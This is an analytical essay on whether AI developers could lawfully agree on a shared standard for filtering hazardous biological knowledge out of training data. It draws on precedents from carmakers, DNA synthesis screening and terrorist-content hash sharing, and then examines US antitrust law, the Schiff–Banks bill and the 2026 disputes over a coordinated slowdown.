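Developers who agreed on a common boundary could treat it as a minimum and remove more knowledge than it requires, or stop there and tell critics they had met the industry standard. No common boundary exists to study, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Two groups of carmakers cooperated on pollution controls, companies that make DNA to order adopted a joint screening protocol, and internet platforms built a shared database of terrorist material.

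### American carmakers and smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association for agreeing not to compete on pollution controls. TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* noted that the federal government had itself encouraged the companies to work together. A Chrysler vice president had defended the joint effort in 1955 by arguing that companies could solve a public problem sooner if they shared knowledge and divided the work. Supporters of a common boundary make a similar argument.

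The fullest account is a confidential Justice Department memorandum that a congressman placed in the Congressional Record (1971). It gives the prosecutors' side of a case that never went to trial, but it quotes the companies' documents at length.

In 1955 the trade association's members, who made nearly 99% of American cars and trucks, agreed to let one another use their patents on pollution devices without charge. This could have spread good devices quickly, but it also meant that a company gained little by inventing one. If an outside inventor licensed a device to one carmaker, the others could have it at the same royalty, so the inventor couldn't charge them more. The prosecutors also described understandings that no company would advertise its own solution, that all would announce a device together, and that none would install it before an agreed date.

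The effect is clearest for a simple valve. Before any controls, about a quarter of a car's pollutants escaped from the crankcase, the housing around the engine's crankshaft. In 1959 General Motors found that a valve long used to keep dirt out of military engines would stop most of these emissions. The valve cost buyers $5 to $10, according to TIME. The carmakers fitted it to their 1961 models in California. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit it nationwide on 1962 models, and a Ford engineer saw no obstacle, but no company did. When the trade association asked members for reasons to refuse, a General Motors engineer observed that the association was "specifically looking for problems that will justify a negative decision". The valve became standard on 1963 models, after a senator threatened legislation.

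Chrysler's experience shows how such an agreement can hold back a company that wants to do more. Its engineers had developed a cleaner engine system, perhaps as early as 1960. In 1961, one of them told a Du Pont manager that the rest of the industry would punish Chrysler for seeking California's approval on its own. In 1964, Chrysler supplied Los Angeles County with about 1,000 cars fitted with the system, and the county decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible. Ford then offered the county cars with its own exhaust device, and the two companies briefly competed to make cleaner cars. But Chrysler gave in to pressure from its rivals and did not fit the system generally until they all had something similar on their 1966 California models.

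California law required exhaust controls on new cars within a year of the state certifying any two devices. The carmakers announced that they aimed to add controls to their 1967 models, although Ford was privately preparing to do so for 1966. In June 1964 the state certified four devices, all from companies outside the car industry. Within weeks the carmakers said they could meet the standard on 1966 models after all.

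According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), a grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled the civil case in 1969 without admitting liability. Fifteen states then claimed, in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), that the air would have been much cleaner without the agreement, but this claim never led to a measurement of the delay. An appeals court dismissed the lawsuits of 22 states because the harm they wanted to repair was environmental rather than economic, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The evidence supports a delay of about a year for the valve but is less clear for exhaust controls.

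A later version of the settlement, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices or to restrict one another's installation dates, but allowed otherwise lawful joint research. By then Congress had already taken over the timetable. According to a U.S. Senate hearing, a 1970 law required carmakers to cut two major pollutants by 90% within about five years.

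The case resembles AI most closely in its incentives. A pollution device added to a car's cost without making it faster or better looking. Filtering training data similarly adds cost without improving performance, and filtering too much makes the model worse for some paying customers. Developers could therefore have an even stronger motive than the carmakers to agree that none will filter more than the others. There is no public evidence that they have done this. Such an agreement would be harder to detect than the carmakers' was, because California could measure exhaust emissions, whereas outsiders have no agreed way to measure what a developer filters.

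### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

The European case is narrower and better documented, because the companies admitted their part in it. Many diesel cars reduce nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Injecting more can clean the exhaust better, but buyers dislike the larger tank or more frequent refills this requires.

From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also told one another how much AdBlue they expected their cars to use. The European Commission's competition department explained in the letter that closed *Case AT.40178* (2021) that this conduct could limit exhaust cleaning beyond the legal requirement. Each company could be more confident that its rivals would not offer a noticeably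 cleaner car. The Commission said the companies avoided "over-fulfilment" of the law, according to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021).

The Commission fined Volkswagen €502,362,000 and BMW €372,827,000, according to its announcement, reprinted in EACCNY's *Antitrust*. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that the Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called the case one of "legitimate technical cooperation" that "went wrong", as quoted in DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities*.

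The same companies also cooperated on several other aspects of the technology, and the competition department saw no reason to pursue that cooperation. They standardised the filler neck so that any AdBlue bottle or pump would fit any car. They wrote joint specifications for some parts, which set minimum quality requirements and left each company free to demand more. They also developed a common software platform for dosing the fluid, but each company supplied the settings for its own models.

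This comparison is unusually useful because the companies, the technology and the period were largely the same. Sharing a set of labelled examples, with each developer free to filter more, would resemble the carmakers' joint specifications. An agreement on how much virology to leave in models would be closer to the carmakers' agreement on tank size. Exchanging plans could have a similar effect even without an explicit limit. If each company knew before training that its rivals would remove only the minimum, it would have less reason to remove more. Waiting until after a model's release to publish what its filter did carries less of this risk.

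The competition department said the conduct was capable of limiting progress but did not estimate the additional pollution, so the case does not show how much cleaner the cars would have been without it.

### DNA synthesis companies

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A customer could in principle order part of a dangerous pathogen, so many suppliers check both the sequence and the customer. In 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and adopted a common protocol. Members compare each gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, have staff review suspicious matches, verify customers and keep records.

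Two of the largest suppliers initially proposed a standard based on automated comparison with a fixed list, which would have been quicker and cheaper. A rival group, based mainly in Germany, wanted human experts to examine every suspicious match. For some months in 2009 the industry had two competing drafts. The consortium, which included both of the suppliers behind the cheaper proposal, eventually required human review as well. The stricter draft probably helped, because it let customers and governments see what the cheaper one left out. A single committee dominated by the largest companies might have settled on the fixed list.

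The International Gene Synthesis Consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. That is high for a voluntary agreement, but a customer refused by a member would go to a company outside the consortium. Screening takes staff time and slows some orders, so companies that skip it can charge less. The consortium's protocol has improved screening among members but has done little about other companies. A common boundary among the largest US AI developers would probably have the same result.

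The US government has tried to close the gap through conditions on research funding. Its 2010 guidance was voluntary, but a framework published in 2024 would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have given suppliers a commercial reason to do so. In May 2025, soon after those requirements were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed that August without a replacement. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, kept the idea of tying federal money to screening and also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, which would make it harder for a customer refused by one supplier to buy from another.

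Companies in this field have also corrected shared mistakes. In 2025, researchers reported a weakness in several suppliers' screening software after working with the software's makers to fix it. Joint tests of screening tools, like those of Laird and colleagues, have also helped correct such mistakes.

Like DNA suppliers, AI developers need specialists to say which biological information is hazardous. But a DNA supplier examines one order at a time and can telephone the customer, while a developer that filters training data has no customer to ask. If the supplier wrongly stops an order, the scientist finds out within days and can explain the project.

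### The database of terrorist content

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of terrorist images and videos. It contains hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from each file, instead of the files. When one company removes a video and adds its hash, the others can automatically find copies on their own services. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the same companies founded in 2017, now runs the database and has grown to more than two dozen members. Small platforms benefit most, since few of them have the resources to find and assess such material themselves.

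At first the database mainly covered material linked to groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which critics pointed out consisted largely of Islamist organisations. After a gunman broadcast an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, the companies added hashes for more than 800 versions of the video. They also created a procedure for adding attackers' own footage of future attacks, whether or not the attackers belong to a listed group. In 2021 GIFCT decided to extend the database to attackers' manifestos, terrorist publications and links to web pages.

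Each addition had a good reason. But the database's scope mostly widened, because companies face public anger when they leave up a murderer's video and seldom hear about a video they wrongly removed. AI developers would face the same imbalance. After an attack by someone a model had helped, a common boundary could widen as quickly as the database did after the Christchurch attack.

Members are formally free to decide what to do with a match. A platform may keep a video that another has removed, for example because a news organisation posted it. But a small company that joined because it lacks reviewers is unlikely to examine every match, so one member's judgement can determine what many platforms remove. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels". Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that outsiders can't inspect the database,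 since a hash doesn't reveal what the file contains, and that a person whose video is in it can only appeal to each platform separately. Human rights researchers have been especially worried about footage of war crimes, which software can mistake for propaganda.

The shared database's error rate is not publicly known, but a case at Meta shows how such errors can persist. Meta had a similar internal bank of banned images, and someone mistakenly added a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia. The software then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, reported in 2022 that 215 people had appealed and that 98% of them had won. These appeals corrected individual posts, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

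A shared filter could fail in the same way and be harder to correct. People whose posts disappear usually receive a notice, which is why 215 of them could complain. Authors receive no notice when a developer deletes their papers from training data. If many scientists complained to one developer about a model's poor knowledge of a subject, that developer might restore the material without telling the body that maintained the shared examples, and every other member would continue to remove it. A common boundary would therefore need one place for complaints, with the power to correct the common text and a duty to tell every member.

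### When a minimum becomes a maximum

| Agreement | Could members do more than the standard? | Who outside could check? | How did mistakes get corrected? | Could customers go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers | Not before the agreed date | California's regulators, by measuring exhaust | Outside inventors and new laws forced changes | Hardly, except when Chrysler broke ranks |
| German carmakers | Not on tank size or refill distance | Nobody knew of the agreement until Daimler revealed it | The Commission intervened | Yes, to other makes, but buyers didn't know of the agreement |
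| DNA suppliers | Yes | Researchers who test screening software | Joint tests and software updates | Yes, including customers who want to avoid screening |
| Internet platforms | Yes, and they could also do less | Hardly anyone | Through each platform's own appeals | Yes, but the same hashes may be in use there |

The clearest difference between the two car cases and the DNA protocol is the freedom to exceed the standard. Companies also have to be free to say publicly that they exceed it. Chrysler's cleaner engines put pressure on Ford only because Los Angeles County knew about them, and the American carmakers' rule against competitive publicity would have weakened that pressure even if each company could have chosen its own date. A common core could still hold safeguards down if it let developers add to it but discouraged them from publicizing the additions.

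The platforms are all free to exceed their shared standard, but that freedom does not prevent them from removing too much, which is what their critics worry about. A limit on what developers remove from training data is sometimes desirable, since it could stop an overcautious company from filtering out ordinary virology. Such a limit differs from the carmakers' agreement if scientists outside the companies have asked for it, its reasons are public, and it lists specific subjects that should stay. A general promise not to filter more than one's rivals has none of these features.

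Outside scrutiny appears to matter for both kinds of mistake. California's regulators could test a rival device and show that the carmakers' timetable was unnecessarily slow. Nobody outside GIFCT can run a comparable check on a hash that shouldn't be in the database. Testing alone was not enough in Germany, where the authorities could check whether a car met the legal limit but could not tell why no company went much further. An auditor of a common boundary would therefore need to see the agreement and the members' discussions about it, as well as the finished models.

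Customers' ability to go elsewhere is harder to judge because it also helps people who want to avoid safeguards. Los Angeles County used it to reward the cleaner car, but someone refused by a DNA supplier that screens can use it to find one that doesn't. It raises safeguards when buyers want them and can tell which suppliers have them. Most users of AI models want a knowledgeable model, so ordinary competition won't reward a stricter filter. Governments and other large buyers could reward one by preferring models that pass a demanding test, as the 2024 framework on DNA tried to do with research money.

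Four cases can't establish which of these conditions matters most, and the choice of cases makes cooperation look worse than it probably is. Agreements that restrict safeguards end in lawsuits and leave a detailed record, while a technical standard that works well attracts little attention. Outsiders know about the German filler neck partly because it appeared in the file of a cartel investigation.

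A minimum can also become a maximum without any agreement to stop there. A company that meets the shared standard can point to it when regulators, journalists or courts ask about its safeguards, and its managers may find it hard to justify spending more. The best protection is a standard that rises as methods improve. Under California's law, approval of any two devices, whoever made them, set a deadline for carmakers, so they did not get to decide when better controls were feasible. A common boundary could work similarly. If two independent teams showed that a stronger filter worked on large models without much damage to legitimate knowledge, every member would have to match that result in its next training run. Unlike the inventors of exhaust devices, these teams would need realistic data and a great deal of computing power, which developers or governments would have to provide.

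## What competition law allows rival developers to agree on

Most versions of a common boundary, including a rule that every member match the best available filter, would be agreements among competitors about what they sell, and such agreements are suspect under competition law. Broadly, US law seems to allow developers to write a definition of hazardous knowledge together. Their legal risk increases if they promise one another to follow it, and increases further if they punish companies that don't.

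### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover almost any business contract. For example, a bakery that promises to buy all its flour from one mill can no longer buy from another. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

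Section 1 applies only to agreements. If Anthropic decided alone to delete every virology paper from its training data, its customers would have no claim under the section, however much worse the model became. But if Anthropic and Google agreed to delete them, customers of either company could sue.

Courts judge agreements in one of two ways, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Some, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market, are automatically illegal, or illegal per se. A plaintiff has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the companies can't defend it by showing they had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition in a particular market. The companies can then show that it also benefited competition,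 and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the court's choice of method matters a lot.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a 1984 decision in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, which was about limits on televised college football, because teams can't hold a competition without agreeing on some rules.

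Customers who win an antitrust suit collect three times their loss, and they can recover the whole sum from any one of the companies in the agreement. Suppose a jury found that an agreement had reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 20 cents a month for ten million people over a year. Their loss would be $24 million, and the companies would owe $72 million plus the plaintiffs' legal fees. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal authorities don't object to the agreement.

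### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that kept its members from competing on price by barring them from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court asks how an agreement affects competition, and companies can't defend the agreement by arguing that competition is itself harmful. If competition is too dangerous in some industry, Congress has to make the exception.

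An agreement in a 1986 case resembles a common boundary more closely. Dentists in Indiana agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, which wanted to use them to check whether treatments were necessary. The dentists argued that insurers would draw the wrong conclusions from X-rays alone and that patients would suffer. The Supreme Court ruled against them, reasoning that a group of sellers may not decide for its customers what information they need. Developers who agreed to remove virology from their models would also withhold information because some people might misuse it.

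The comparison is an inference, and an important difference is that the dentists said they were protecting their own patients, whereas developers would be protecting strangers whom a weapon might kill. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But the engineers lost their case even though they had also appealed to public safety.

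The 1978 decision accepted that a profession's ethical rules may sometimes promote competition, in which case they can pass the rule of reason. Developers would therefore do better to defend a common boundary by its effects on the market. They could argue that a shared definition lets buyers compare models and helps small developers who can't afford their own specialists. Both arguments support a shared definition or test, but they give less support to a promise among companies to remove the same material, because buyers could compare models without that promise.

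### How the law treats standards bodies

Competitors have to cooperate to write building codes or make plugs fit sockets. Courts usually judge such standards under the rule of reason and pay close attention to how they were set. In the 1980s the National Fire Protection Association, whose model electrical code many US states adopted, considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipes sued and won. In its 1988 decision the Supreme Court recognised that private standards can help competition, but only if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

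The body that writes a standard can be liable too. In 1982 the Court ruled against the American Society of Mechanical Engineers because volunteers on one of its committees had used its name to suggest that a new company's boiler part was unsafe. One of the volunteers was an executive at the new company's main competitor. The society had to pay even though it had gained nothing. If one developer's employee misused a common boundary to discredit a competitor's model, the organisation that maintained the boundary could face a similar claim.

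The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to qualifying joint research. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason, and damages are limited to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. In 2004 Congress extended this protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. An independent body that wrote a common definition could therefore qualify, but Google and OpenAI would still risk triple damages if they sat on its committee. Felstead adds that the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

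These rules are hard to follow while keeping detailed removal targets secret, because a company can hardly challenge a biased definition it isn't allowed to see. The body could publish its headings, show the details to any developer that met the same security conditions, and let independent scientists hear appeals. A court would probably find that more acceptable than a list only the largest companies had seen.

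European law leads to similar results through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. It exempts an agreement if the companies prove that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally harmless to competition if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. Sustainability standards receive similar treatment, on conditions that include each company's freedom to set itself a higher standard. It is unclear whether keeping weapons knowledge out of a model counts as sustainability.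 But a common core would allow each company to demand more, as did the German carmakers' joint specifications, which the Commission left alone.

### Where the risk begins

No court appears to have ruled on an agreement about training data, so the table is inferred from the older cases. It lists the safest conduct first.

| What developers do | Is there an agreement? | How a US court would probably judge it |
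|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own boundary | No, unless the announcements depend on one another | Section 1 doesn't apply |
| They share a test set or labelled examples | Yes, to exchange information | Rule of reason, with little risk if they exchange only safety information |
| They adopt a voluntary standard that is open to all | Yes, on a text, but not on what anyone sells | Rule of reason, with little risk if the procedure is fair |
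| They promise one another to stay within it | Yes, on what their products contain | Rule of reason if the promise is narrow, but possibly illegal per se if it resembles a limit on output |
| They shut out firms that don't comply | Yes, to act against competitors | Possibly illegal per se if the group has market power |

A developer that publishes its own boundary is acting alone. Felstead takes the same view of a company that decides on its own to pause development, even under public pressure. The danger is in conditional announcements. If a company wrote that it would remove virology as soon as its three main competitors did, it would be inviting them to agree, and a plaintiff could treat their public replies as acceptance. Companies can avoid this by describing what they have already done and not mentioning competitors.

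Developers who share a test reveal little about their business. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when they evaluated each other's models, though only ones that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators. The legal risk grows if developers discuss release dates or how much each will delete in its next training run. The German carmakers exchanged forecasts of this kind. Developers would not need these discussions if an outside body ran the test and gave each of them only its own results before release.

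**A voluntary standard** goes further because the developers agree on a text, but they haven't agreed on what to sell as long as each is free to ignore it. The steel pipe case suggests that a court would look at who voted on the standard. If the members of the Frontier Model Forum wrote one that their own filters already met and an open-weight developer's did not, that developer would have a good argument that the procedure was biased.

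Serious legal risk begins when developers promise one another to follow the standard. Each can then no longer offer a model with more knowledge, and scientists who want that knowledge can't get it from a competitor. How much this harms competition depends on what the developers remove. Hardly any legitimate customer wants production methods for nerve agents, so a promise to remove them would barely affect the market. A promise to remove most of virology would take something valuable from paying customers, and a plaintiff could describe it as an agreement to make every product worse. A promise to remove at least the core is also safer than a promise to remove exactly the same material, because it leaves developers free to compete to be more careful, a kind of competition that the American carmakers' agreement stopped.

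The features that make a promise credible also make it easier to prove in court. Felstead shows this with a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for pausing development. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In one version, each company decides for itself whether to pause, which is fairly safe legally. In another, the companies sign a formal agreement, and its notices, checks and penalties would be a plaintiff's best evidence.

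Felstead considers an intermediate version more defensible, in which each company signs its own contract with a common auditor and promises its competitors nothing. Developers could use the same arrangement for a common test, each hiring the auditor separately to check its model against the same hidden questions. This would be legally safer than Alaga and Schuett's version because one developer's failure wouldn't oblige the others to do anything. But if the companies signed only because they knew their competitors would sign too, a court could infer that they had an agreement.

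Developers take the greatest risk if they jointly shut out firms that don't comply. In a 1961 case, the American Gas Association refused to give its seal of approval to a new gas burner, and member utilities would not supply gas to customers who used burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to sue and treated the alleged refusal to supply gas as automatically illegal. Later decisions mostly reserve that treatment for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. Amazon, Google and Microsoft might fit this description, since they rent out much of the computing power on which other companies run models. Any one of them could decide alone not to host a model that failed a common test, but if all three agreed not to host it, they could cut its developer off from many customers.

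This limits what a private agreement can do about its main weakness, the developers who stay outside it. Governments have more freedom. They can refuse to buy models that fail a test, or require every developer's models to pass it, and a company that obeys a binding law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Informal approval from officials is much weaker protection, as the American carmakers found. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so signing it probably doesn't protect companies that go on to agree on removal targets among themselves.

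### Why lawful cooperation still worries companies

Much of this would probably survive in court, but a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of defending it. They have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for agreements that were unlikely to do harm. The main zone covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, so the largest AI developers would probably have fallen outside it, but they could still have used the guidelines to see how the agencies would analyse their plans. In the first half of 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidelines, and several groups, including the research organisation RAND, urged them to cover AI safety.

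The clearest evidence that legal worries restrict cooperation comes from Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole testified about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. US companies accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a huge scale. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole said the Forum's members had to take a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

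That is striking, because the companies all want to stop distillation. But the law may not be what keeps them from sharing a boundary of hazardous knowledge. The Forum has published shared taxonomies of biological tests and safeguards without apparent legal trouble. The article also concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Companies that would like an exemption also have a reason to emphasise the law. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, through several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

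Cybersecurity companies had the same worry a decade ago, and some of their lawyers advised them not to share information about attacks with competitors. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing. But agency statements don't bind private plaintiffs or the states, and some companies remained cautious. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which exchanging certain information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. Just Security acknowledges that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, and sees its main benefit as certainty.

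The precedent supports a similar rule for sharing tests and labelled examples. It gives weaker support to a promise to filter, because a bank that warns another about an attack doesn't make its own product worse, and neither bank's customers lose anything.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* is modeled on the 2015 law but goes further. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. The bill lists six kinds of AI security risk, including theft by hostile countries and loss of human control. The one relevant to a common boundary is the potential for AI to "substantially facilitate" the development or use of a CBRN or cyber weapon.

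The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to address a listed risk without violating antitrust law. It defines these to include software and data, so developers could apparently give one another labelled examples or a finished filter. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI if they first sent the Department of Justice a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. A promise to keep weapons knowledge out of training data looks like a limit on training, so it would probably qualify, although supporters of the bill mostly discuss delayed releases.

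The conditions are strict:

- The companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose.
- A company that receives information or assistance must use it for AI security and have internal controls to limit other uses.
- The Attorney General can ask a court to stop even a well-meant agreement by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall.

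Developers who agreed to remove only weapons protocols could meet the purpose condition fairly easily. They would have more trouble with dual-use virology, especially if one of them also sold a restricted biology model to vetted laboratories. That company would gain customers when the same knowledge was removed from every other model, and a plaintiff would argue that the developers intended this. An agreement on what to keep might not qualify at all. Scientists have good reasons to want a list of ordinary biology that no developer should remove, but such a list protects useful knowledge and doesn't reduce a listed risk, so it would have to be defensible under existing law.

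The bill is unclear about boycotts. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary, lists them among the things that stay illegal, but the bill's text applies that restriction only to exchanging information and assistance. The part on agreed limits covers the deployment "of artificial intelligence" without specifying whose, so three cloud companies could try to argue that refusing to host a competitor's loosely filtered model was a protected limit on deployment. They would still have to notify the government and prove that they had no commercial motive, which would be difficult. Congress could easily close this gap.

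The Department of Justice would also have to withhold the notices from the public, so developers could agree on a wide boundary without scientists learning which subjects it covered. Secrecy would protect details that could help an attacker, but it conflicts with the argument that people who lose access to knowledge should have a say in the decision.

Google supports the bill, as do several technology and AI policy groups. Just Security's article calls abuse "highly unlikely" under these conditions, but its authors helped shape the bill. The matching House bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), has sponsors from both parties, including Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act. It went to the Judiciary Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and the 2026 entry for it on the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists no later action. Neither chamber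 appears to have voted on the bill.

Supporters also tried a faster route by seeking to add an exemption to the defence policy bill, which Congress passes every year and to which members often attach other measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. No public source confirms that the exemption survived those negotiations.

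### The fight over an exemption

The politics became harder in September, when the debate moved from sharing security information to slowing AI down. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow development together and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

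Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a California federal court on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their central claim that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

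The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. The companies will presumably answer that endorsing an idea in public is different from promising to carry it out, and courts generally require more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour by competitors. No court appears to have ruled on the case yet. Even if the case fails, it shows how quickly a public exchange between chief executives can lead to a lawsuit, which is a good reason for developers to discuss a common definition through an independent body.

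FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to the companies' motives. They were asking for both regulations that would keep new competitors out and an exemption from antitrust law, and Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving a personal opinion. Ferguson doesn't oppose all guidance on cooperation, and in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the same suspicion within the administration. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects an established company from newcomers.

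Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also opposed an exemption, telling a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", although they support structured safety talks.

Antitrust specialists also mostly opposed an exemption, but many wanted clearer rules. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied panel how the law should treat companies that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities. Six of the seven respondents in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption, and four of those six favoured guidance from the agencies. One of the four cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies or courts could weigh safety against competition at all. Another warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive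 standards in the name of safety. The seventh respondent wanted either guidance or an exemption for any explicit coordination.

### How much applies to a shared definition

Most of this dispute is about agreements to slow down, and the strongest legal objection to those is that they limit output. Neither a common definition nor a narrow promise to remove weapons protocols would delay any model or reduce the number of models on the market, and customers would find it hard to show that they had lost anything from such a promise. If the plaintiffs in California won, the ruling would threaten a promise to remove virology far more than a shared test. One of the Chamber's respondents suggested that a standards organisation might deal with safety concerns under current law, which is close to what many supporters of a common boundary propose.

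Ferguson's objection, by contrast, applies at least as well to a boundary as to a slowdown, because large companies could write the boundary to put small and open-weight developers at a disadvantage. An exemption wouldn't prevent this, but open procedures and independent authors might, and they would also help the developers in court.

Developers working on a common definition also have time to consult federal regulators first. A company can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security objects that these often take months, a serious problem for researchers who have just found a dangerous flaw, but specialists would need months to draft a common definition anyway. A favourable letter wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing, but the review would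 reveal any federal objections before developers made commitments to one another.
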